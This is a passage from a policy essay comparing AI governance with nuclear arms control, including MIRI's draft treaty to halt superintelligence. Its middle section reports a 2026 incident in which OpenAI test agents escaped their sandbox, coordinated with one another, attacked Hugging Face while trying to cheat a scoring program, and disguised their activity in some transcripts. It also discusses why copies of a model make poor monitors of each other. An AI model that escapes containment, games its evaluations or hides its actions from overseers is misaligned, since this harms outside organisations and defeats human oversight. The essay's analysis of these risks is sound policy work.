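Civil nuclear power was still easier to replace than AI is likely to be. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and now gets its electricity from other sources. A country that gave up AI would have no single substitute for it, which is another reason to prohibit as little of it as possible.

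The reply is that nobody can yet say where the dangerous part of AI begins. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% uranium-235 and weapons material about 90%, but AI has no agreed equivalent of this measure. The same improvement in reasoning may make a model better at designing drugs, finding flaws in software and deceiving its testers. Even the line between civilian and military nuclear technology was imperfect, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

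A halt is harder to justify if governments put the line in the wrong place. If they set it too low and lose half the growth and medical benefits, the value forgone rises to 30 units, and the halt is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 1.3%. If they set it too high and remove only 10% of the risk, *p* must exceed 1.2%. Both figures are four or five times the threshold for a well-placed line. Most of the benefits may not lie below the line, either. If curing the hardest diseases takes something close to superintelligence, the most dangerous increase in capability could also be the most valuable.

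The strength of the rejoinder depends on the danger. Clark's tests with the nuclear agency are possible because the government already knows which facts about weapons are sensitive, and experts can identify sensitive facts in biology too. The *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* interview contains no comparable method for loss of control, where the danger is what a system might do by itself rather than the information it gives a user.

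## Agents that broke out of tests, and nuclear command and control

An AI agent is a model that can run programs and take many steps towards a goal without supervision. It chooses those steps itself, whereas a nuclear warhead does nothing until someone orders its use. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, although nobody had told them to.

### What the agents did

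OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access.

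The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of these found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal server. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July.

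Most of the agents had tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the program made no such check.

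Early reports suggested that the agents had not realised they were doing anything wrong. In Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. METR's later reading of the transcripts supports the claim that the agents weren't trying to break things, since they were trying to get a better score. However, some agents noted that the attack fell outside their task and joined it anyway. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

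### Who noticed

Hugging Face was the first to notice the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the public models on its site. The company did not know whose system was responsible.

OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI linked the incident to Hugging Face the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered the link when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

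Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared server, but the managers who handled the outage did not know what the other team had seen. Staff rebuilt the server and restarted the tests, and the agents found a new way to communicate within days.

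Stuart Russell called the episode a "significant loss of control" (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). OpenAI could still stop its agents, but for more than a week it did not know that it needed to. It began ending the test runs once it understood what was happening.

### Incidents at other companies

Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. Meta and Google also each disclosed hacking incidents during security tests, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

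Bloomberg reports that Irregular, an Israeli company, oversaw tests in which such incidents occurred at all four developers. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that his staff had set up the isolation incorrectly and that the models had not subverted any safeguards. If he is right, those incidents are evidence of careless testing more than of models defeating their restraints. His explanation does not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI ran that test itself and its agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

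### How serious the incidents were

None of these incidents caused large-scale harm, and none shows that AI could cause human extinction or keep running despite its developer's efforts to shut it down. The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, because the agents depended on computers that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI had also weakened the models' safeguards, so the episode is weak evidence of how often a released product would behave this way.

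METR's evidence also has limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information, although METR says it disclosed any important removals in the report. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools to read them.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot. As one of the investigators, she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but she found large teams working together. This is good evidence that current models can coordinate on a goal that no human gave them. She also suggests that it might be the last warning, but this is a forecast that the incident can't confirm.

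### How a nuclear order works

In the United States only the president can order a nuclear attack, and nobody else has to agree. An aide follows the president with the "football", a briefcase containing attack options and communications equipment. The president carries the "biscuit", a card with codes that prove the president's identity. Officers at a military command centre check the code and send a short encrypted order to the crews. Land-based missiles could launch a few minutes later.

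Other safeguards prevent anyone from using a weapon without such an order. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. Two officers in a missile bunker must both verify the order and turn their keys at the same moment, and a crew in a second bunker normally must send the same command. Many weapons also have coded locks, called permissive action links, which the United States began fitting to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. A soldier or thief who seizes a locked weapon cannot arm it without a code from higher command, and several wrong guesses can disable the weapon.

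These safeguards can also block genuine orders. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a weapon should always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise. Suppose each of three independent safeguards stops 90% of unauthorised attempts but also blocks 2% of genuine orders. Together they stop 99.9% of unauthorised attempts but block about 6% of genuine orders. The US Navy went without coded locks on its submarine missiles for decades, partly because a submarine might be out of contact when war began.

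AI developers face a similar conflict. OpenAI's agents needed to install software to do their work, so the company connected them to the shared server, and they reached the internet through it. Hugging Face had the opposite problem when its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack. The models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. A restriction on publishing such models would therefore have hindered the analysis, which is a drawback even for people worried about dangerous AI.

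### Why the same safeguards are weaker for agents

Maness (2026) argues in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* that AI developers should learn from how the United States controls nuclear weapons and keeps humans accountable. An AI version might require one person to authenticate any order that lets an agent act outside a test, and a second person to approve it. This would stop a reckless employee but would not have helped in July, when no employee gave an order.

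A lock on a warhead has to resist people, because the warhead does not try to open it. A sandbox has to resist the agents inside. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999<sup>1200</sup> ≈ 70%,

and if the agents can communicate, the successful one can tell the rest. These figures are invented, but METR did find that the agents reached goals together that none could have reached alone.

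The two-person rule works because two officers are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. If each would wrongly approve an action with probability *q*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both approve it is

*q*<sup>2</sup> + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

With *q* at 1%, this probability is one in 10,000 if there is no correlation and about one in 200 if the correlation is 0.5. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so their errors are probably highly correlated, and a second copy is a poor check on the first. In July the agents persuaded one another to continue. A human supervisor or a differently trained model would be a better second officer, if it could keep up with thousands of agents.

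The agents also tampered with the evidence. METR found that agents had disguised what they were doing in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. An IAEA inspector has to allow for records falsified by a state, but not by the nuclear material itself. An AI agent may alter the logs used to inspect it, so separate monitoring is more important for an AI developer than in a nuclear plant.

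### A bomb over North Carolina

Nuclear weapons have also nearly caused disasters that nobody intended. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its crew and dropping two hydrogen bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its arming sequence, much as it would have after a deliberate release. It was more than 200 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

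The bomb's mechanisms responded to signals as they were built to, even though no one had decided to drop it. OpenAI's agents likewise pursued what their training had rewarded. The company found that attempts to cheat had increased during an earlier training run and that the training then reinforced them.

Engineers could find the weak points in the Goldsboro bomb's design and build better switches. In 1968 the Pentagon required new weapons to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident such as a crash. Most AI proposals lack such a threshold. AI developers cannot yet calculate a comparable figure, but they can count incidents. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its three incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. That is about 21 incidents per million runs. Each was far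 less serious than a nuclear explosion, but nobody knows what the rate would be for a more capable model on a different task.

### Gibbons on three parts of the analogy

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons policy, wrote about the July incident in *War on the Rocks* in September 2026. She thinks writers on the nuclear analogy have neglected command and control, safety, and the use of the Manhattan Project as a model.

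Gibbons compares the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of AI company heads like Altman and Amodei to release a model that could eventually harm millions. Many people think one person has too much power in both cases. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. But a president is elected and can be removed, and officers may refuse an illegal order, whereas a company head answers to investors. Gibbons concludes that only regulation covering every company can make up for the weaker checks on company heads.

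Impeachment takes at least weeks, and a president could launch nuclear missiles in minutes, so only a refusal by the military could stop a launch in time. A company usually takes weeks to prepare an AI release, which gives a regulator a real chance to intervene. Outside control may therefore be easier to arrange for AI releases than for nuclear launches. Control over releases would not have prevented the July attack, though, because the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

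Her second point is about "surety", the US military's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. States guard their warheads closely, while AI companies make money by spreading their models widely. Gibbons argues that if the models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they need the same surety as nuclear weapons, and she suspects this will be much harder to achieve. She recommends stricter sandboxes and suggests it may be necessary to delay the release of more capable models and strictly limit AI that improves itself. These measures are underspecified by the six questions, since she gives no threshold, inspector or penalty. Stricter sandboxes are the closest to actionable, because each company can start on its own.

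Gibbons also writes that the agents' task turned out not to be impossible, but according to METR, many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to be marked as successful without solving them. This matters for safety because an agent that deceives the scorer, unlike one that finds an unexpected solution, may report success on work it never did. That would be especially dangerous if the work were safety research.

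When discussing the Manhattan Project, Gibbons recalls the letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939, which warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret. Gibbons wants the government to have space and time to deal with the threats from AI, which is hard to reconcile with a crash programme. The history supports her caution. The project was started out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, about 70 of its scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard that sought to restrict the bomb's use.

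### Whether Chernobyl is a better comparison

Some people who worry about AI had said years earlier that the Chernobyl disaster was a better comparison than the bomb. They argued that governments build nuclear weapons to threaten destruction, whereas a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would be an accident. Mutual assured destruction also has no obvious counterpart when the danger comes from one's own AI.

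The July attack fits that comparison well. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986 during a test for which operators had disabled some of its safety systems. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. OpenAI had also reduced safeguards for a test, and another organisation noticed the consequences first.

But accidents and weapons are hard to separate. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computers, and a government that wanted AI for cyberwarfare would train that ability on purpose. Reactors also differ from superintelligence because they can fail one at a time. After Chernobyl, engineers studied the wreckage and modified other reactors of the same type, whereas an accident with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

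The Manhattan Project is a closer precedent for that last danger. Before the first nuclear test, its physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled that a colleague asked him to check the arithmetic. It seemed correct to him, but he could not vouch for the formulas because nobody had done experiments at such energies. The physicists at least had a theory to calculate from, which Narayanan and Kapoor find missing for extinction by AI.

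### Whether fear of accidents helps rivals cooperate

Nobody wants an accident, so rivals should find it easier to agree on preventing one than on giving up a weapon. Cold War history offers some support. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and to notify each other at once of any incident that risked a nuclear war. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

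The obvious reply is that developers may accept the risk of an accident in order to win. A simple model shows when they would. Two rivals have agreed to slow down, which removes the risk of an accident and leaves each with an even chance of succeeding first. Each values its own success at 1, the other's at *b* and an accident at 0. If one secretly speeds up, it will certainly finish first, but with a probability *r* of causing an accident. It does better by keeping the agreement if

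(1 + *b*) / 2 > 1 − *r*, or *r* > (1 − *b*) / 2.

| Value of the rival's success (*b*) | Risk above which it is better to keep the agreement (*r*) |
|---|---|
| 0.98, as for a new type of power station | 1% |
| 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.2, as for a decisive weapon | 40% |

It matters little which country first gets cheap nuclear power, so even a small risk of an accident is a good reason to be careful. But a developer will take much larger risks if a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a disaster. The comparison with Chernobyl therefore makes cooperation look easier than it would be among governments that expect superintelligence to bring military dominance.

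Each side also acts on its own estimate of *r*. Suppose *b* is 0.6 and the true risk is 30%. Both sides should keep the agreement, but a side that believes its system has only a 5% chance of failing will break it. Developers have reason to be overconfident, because they choose their own safety methods and know less about their rivals'.

The incidents of 2026 should make such confidence harder to sustain, because four leading developers reported them within months. OpenAI delayed its largest training runs, and Anthropic, which had reviewed its own tests, urged other laboratories to do the same. However, a company that blames a contractor's mistake may conclude that its models are safe once the mistake is corrected, and a foreign government may decide that only American companies are careless.

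An agreement to report AI accidents would be easier to specify than a limit on capability. It could require every developer to tell the victim and a public registry within, say, 24 hours of discovering that an agent had entered an outside system without permission. Regulators could inspect security logs and fine companies that failed to report. Even this modest rule would have a weakness, because a developer can report only what it has noticed. In the July attack, Hugging Face published its account three days before OpenAI's alarm went off.

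## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

A duty to report accidents assumes that companies will go on building more capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop them, because they think the first serious accident with a superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky founded MIRI, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. Two months later, MIRI published a draft treaty of fifteen articles. It is probably the most detailed answer to the complaint that people who fear extinction have no concrete proposals.

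### The book and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. Reason's critical review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, says Yudkowsky and Soares would also make AI research a crime and have an international coalition destroy rogue data centres by cyberattack or sabotage.

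Clara Collier, who is herself worried about superintelligence, reports in *More Was Possible* that more mainstream AI safety organisations think nobody could implement such policies and that doing so would wreck the world economy. She argues that the chip limit depends on a forecast in which one AI improves its own code until no other system can restrain it and the amount of hardware it has hardly matters, so even a small cluster is a threat. If several AIs instead improve over years, researchers can learn from the weaker ones, and a looser limit might be enough. Collier complains that the book barely defends its forecast of a sudden jump, and Yudkowsky replied that his argument does not need one.

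Some reviewers who liked the book more still would not rely on a ban alone. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% and looks for the least bad incremental steps. He guesses that MIRI's own figure is 95 to 99%, which would justify almost any sacrifice. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* recommends putting most of the effort into reducing risk on the way to superintelligence. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that the book comes close to relying on a single approach. He added that he knew nobody who put the chance of ruin at only 10% and still thought a global moratorium was the only way to reduce it. MIRI's treaty team makes nearly that argument for a halt.

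### What the treaty would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it for governments that have already decided to halt the development of superintelligence, and they describe its numbers as best guesses. Much of its structure comes from the NPT, the chemical weapons treaty and US–Soviet arms agreements.

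The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. The council could admit other states later. A technical body under the council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and update the limits. The head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

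The treaty measures clusters against the H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022.

| What the treaty counts | Limit | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | 10<sup>22</sup> | The developer must report the run and get approval |
| Operations used to train an existing model further | 10<sup>23</sup> | Prohibited |
| Operations in any training run | 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |
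| Computing capacity of a chip cluster | 16 H100s | The cluster must be in a declared, monitored facility |

The limits on clusters and training work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed they would need a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so an unregistered cluster would usually be too slow to break the prohibition.

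Each member state would have 120 days to find every larger cluster on its territory and bring it under monitoring. The technical body would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Sellers could supply chips to members fairly freely but would normally have to refuse everyone else. Exporting the machines that make AI chips would need the consent of both the United States and China.

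The treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions cover better AI chips, new ways to manufacture them, and methods for training one model across scattered clusters, which would let developers get around the limit of 16. The technical body would decide which research could continue under supervision and which would have to stop. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

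Inspectors at a declared site could install cameras, measure its power use and rerun some of its work to check the operator's account. They could also insist on slow cables between the chips. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so slow connections allow an existing model to answer questions but make it hard to train a new one. To find undeclared sites, governments would use satellites, sales records, spies and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. A state would have to allow a "challenge inspection" within 24 hours of the council's approval, up to 20 times a year.

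A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on the facilities involved. A member could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

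The restrictions would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving safety problems and broadly agreed on how to control a superintelligence. The authors expect this could take decades.

### One training run and one cluster

China's DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, three times the treaty's limit. China would have to prohibit a new run of that size. If DeepSeek cut the run to a quarter of that size, it would still have to submit its code and an estimate of the compute, and give access to the training data. One American and one Chinese inspector would have to approve the run at the data centre, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if it found something alarming.

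The existing V3 model would be treated more leniently, because DeepSeek has published its weights and no government could recall every copy. People could keep using it and train it further with up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thirtieth of the original run, although anything above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval.

Scher and colleagues list three Nvidia HGX servers with eight H100s each, in one university building, as an example of a cluster that the treaty covers. The 24 chips are worth about $750,000 at the price above. The government would have to enter their serial numbers in a register and update it every 90 days. It would probably move the servers to a larger data centre, and the researchers would use them over the internet. Moving a server again would require two weeks' notice and the technical body's permission. A burnt-out chip would count as working until someone certified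 its destruction.

The researchers could still run existing models on the servers and train small ones without approval. Training on the servers would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about five days and 10<sup>24</sup> in about sixteen months. Selling one server would reduce the cluster to 16 chips, but the treaty forbids states from splitting clusters to avoid the rule.

### The six questions

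| Question | What the draft provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Member states, led by the United States and China | How many other states would accept rules that those two control |
| What must they do? | Stop large training runs and some research, and declare chip clusters | Exactly which research is forbidden |
| At what threshold? | 10<sup>24</sup> operations and 16 H100s | The precise definition of an AI chip |
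| How does anyone check? | Inspectors, cameras, intelligence and whistleblowers | Reliable ways to tell permitted uses of chips from forbidden ones |
| What follows a breach? | Loss of hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | What the council does when one of its own members cheats |
| What if others refuse? | No chips, then the same penalties | What to do about a nuclear-armed state that will not back down |

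The most serious gap concerns cheating by a council member, because the council includes the United States and China, the states most able to build a superintelligence. A challenge inspection needs the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the draft's model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes against it. MIRI's draft partly compensates by keeping American and Chinese inspectors at declared sites all the time. Each government would also run its own intelligence effort and could act on credible evidence without waiting for the council.

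Even with these gaps, the draft answers more of the questions than any other proposal so far, and critics can no longer object that they don't know what its supporters want.

### Science, business and free inquiry

The draft treaty raises Yudkowsky and Soares's limit from eight chips to sixteen, which still covers a good deal of ordinary work. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so fifty powerful gaming machines in one building might exceed the limit if the technical body counted their processors as AI chips.

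Scher and colleagues reply that very few individuals own 16 H100s, and that many companies already rent chips and use them remotely. The technical body could also exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But either the United States or China could veto an exemption, so a Brazilian hospital that wanted to train a large diagnostic model might have to wait for both to agree.

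Collier reports the charge that such policies would ruin the economy. That charge fits this draft less well than it would fit an outright ban on chips, because companies would keep their data centres and go on selling access to existing models. However, they would lose the future models that investors have already paid for. The authors accept that their plan would cost industry and financial markets a great deal, and that people would forgo some of the benefits that make AI so much harder to give up than nuclear weapons. Neither they nor Collier give a figure for the loss.

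The limits on research are harder to defend in a free society because they extend to teaching and publishing. The authors say they dislike them too. But a limit on compute alone would not stay effective, since better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability requires, sometimes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold, as much as two years of ordinary progress.

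Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about making nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The precedent is shaky, partly because the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule violates free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Court could rule. Nuclear secrets also began inside a wartime government project, whereas companies and universities have already published much of what a developer needs to know about AI.

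The authors think enforcement is possible because advanced AI depends on so few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track their jobs and pay them to do other work, as an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. This might prevent a large secret project, but it would do little to stop a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers. The authors concede that such a group would be hard to find.

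They respond to the worry that all this monitoring invites authoritarian rule by arguing that the present course is worse, because a private company could end up with a superintelligence controlled by ten people or fewer. That reply will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is fifty years away would be accepting surveillance now for protection from a distant danger.

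### Force against a nuclear power

When Yudkowsky proposed bombing rogue data centres in 2023, a reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that governments had never signed a treaty to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor. They had sometimes used force against nuclear programmes, but with more restraint. MIRI's draft comes close to such a treaty. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression.

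Scher and colleagues answer that frightened states will attack regardless of what a treaty says, so it is better for the treaty to specify when they may. An attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, strike only what was necessary and stop once the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet worm and the strikes on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025. But a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty would not have agreed to tolerate an attack, and it could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq and Iran did not have.

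The treaty presumes that anyone who trains AI above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Governments would therefore not have to guess how close a rival was to building it, which is also true of MIRI's preferred version of MAIM. But leaders would still have to judge which violations justified a war.

They might have little time to decide. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could exceed the treaty's limit in under three hours and reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days. The accused state has five of those days to answer the complaint. Destroying the chips would solve this problem, since a state that cheated might then need a decade to replace them. The authors decided against this to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

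### Whether anyone would sign

The authors admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They think neither could usefully stop alone. An American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a public campaign suddenly creates it. The paper proposes reaching the treaty in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start to track chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. Next they would negotiate limits on training while testing inspections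 together, and finally they would turn those limits into an international agreement.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made a shorter case for prohibition in Persuasion in June 2026. He argues that governments can monitor the development of superintelligence because it depends on a few chip companies and on data centres visible from space. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists recently tracked the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and form a group of countries that would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. He warns that smaller chips and better algorithms could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

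Miotti concedes that there is "minimal appetite in Washington" for international cooperation. He says people were equally pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the absence of nuclear attacks is evidence of restraint among states that had the bomb, whereas a ban on superintelligence has to stop everyone from building it. His plan is easier to support than MIRI's partly because it leaves out details that people would argue about, such as a compute limit and who would carry out inspections.

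His better argument is that no government should want a machine that could overpower its own armed forces. If leaders believed this, a ban would serve their interests and they would have less reason to cheat. But many of them now seem to think that whoever builds superintelligence will control it.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have considered an equally radical plan before. In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists, whose leading thinker was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), they proposed that an international authority take control of all the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards. Countries would not have to trust one another to run mines and bomb-fuel plants safely, because no country would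 own any. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. In June, Baruch told the delegates that they faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Baruch added swift penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them.

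The plan failed largely because the two sides disagreed about who should act first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb project in return for an American promise to disarm later. Soviet diplomats wanted the United States to destroy its weapons before controls began. They also refused to give up the veto, which protected them in an organisation where they expected to lose most votes. The negotiations dragged on until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

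Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other dangerous technologies. They find that radical schemes can win broad support when people fear for their survival, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical". A government can safely back a plan that it expects its rival to reject. In passages reproduced in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, they write that such a scheme is more likely to become official policy when the technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is already in crisis. They also note that everyone had seen what the bomb did to cities, while a future technology may do no visible harm before governments have to act.

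MIRI's draft avoids some of Baruch's mistakes. It lets owners keep their chips, gives both leading powers a veto and would have them stop at the same time. But enforcement would be weaker, because the veto that would make the treaty acceptable to China and the United States could also protect either of them from punishment.

China might still see the bargain much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's. It would no longer have to catch up with American models, but the treaty would also stop it from designing better AI chips or developing new ways to make them. The United States could veto its purchases of foreign chipmaking machines. Chinese companies would remain behind Nvidia and TSMC for as long as the halt lasted. The paper lists the loss of America's technological lead among the plan's drawbacks but discusses this grievance less. A version that Beijing could accept might have to guarantee it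 a share of the permitted chips.

Signore Galilei concludes that limited, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single authority with a monopoly. The IAEA, a weaker body founded in 1957, supports this conclusion. But three countries had already tested the bomb by then, and MIRI would reply that even one country with superintelligence would be too many.

### Vague or infeasible

Critics called the open letters vague, and they call MIRI's treaty impossible, so people who fear extinction from AI seem to face criticism whether their proposals are modest or detailed. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty on the book's website, acknowledges this difficulty. When members of Congress asked MIRI which laws would help, it saw a choice between measures that are easier to pass but less useful and measures that might solve the problem but are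 much harder to pass.

Each complaint can be fair. The 2023 statement on extinction left everyone free to carry on as before, and no government is about to sign MIRI's draft. But it is unfair to demand details from campaigners and then call them extreme for providing any. A critic who thinks no version could work should say so at the start, since more detail would not change the critic's mind.

It also matters why a proposal is infeasible. If leaders could carry it out but don't want to, they may change their minds, and their reluctance does not show that they are right. MIRI agrees that leaders are unwilling and is trying to persuade them. If leaders could not carry out the proposal even if they wanted to, the proposal needs to change.

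Parts of the draft have this second problem. The treaty gives states 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100s, but in an appendix the authors don't expect states to register clusters of that size until the second year. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. In August 2025, they assumed that existing models were too weak to speed up the creation of a superintelligence when people merely ran them. If that is no longer true, inspectors would have to monitor what models do as well as how developers train them, which the authors warn would be more intrusive and might become impossible.

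A higher limit would be easier to enforce. The table keeps the draft's rule of thumb that an unregistered cluster should need two years to break the prohibition.

| Training limit (operations) | Largest unregistered cluster (H100s) | How hard larger clusters are to find, on the authors' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 | Very hard |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 160 | Hard |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 1,600 | Uncertain |
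| 10<sup>27</sup> | 16,000 | Fairly easy |

Raising the limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> would spare universities and most businesses. It would also allow as much extra capability as about four years of better algorithms, if efficiency triples annually. The authors prefer the more cautious limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Because the treaty uses numerical limits, someone who thinks the danger begins at a much larger scale could keep its structure and change the numbers.

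The paper's list of steps governments could take immediately is mostly vague again. It includes setting up hotlines, funding verification research and starting to track chips, generally without a deadline, budget or threshold. The dilemma therefore reappears within a single document, but intermediate measures are possible. For instance, the United States and China could agree to notify each other thirty days before any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a data centre with more than 10,000 chips. They would not need a third country's consent to begin. Satellites can already find most buildings of that size, and if one government failed to give notice, the other could stop giving it too.

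That agreement would be useful for testing whether the two governments can check each other's declarations while the consequences of a mistake are still tolerable. It would not prevent superintelligence, and a government that wanted to cheat could easily hide a run. But it would require much less trust than MIRI's treaty, under which each government would have to halt its most valuable research, relying on those checks.

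## Proposals to slow the frontier in 2026

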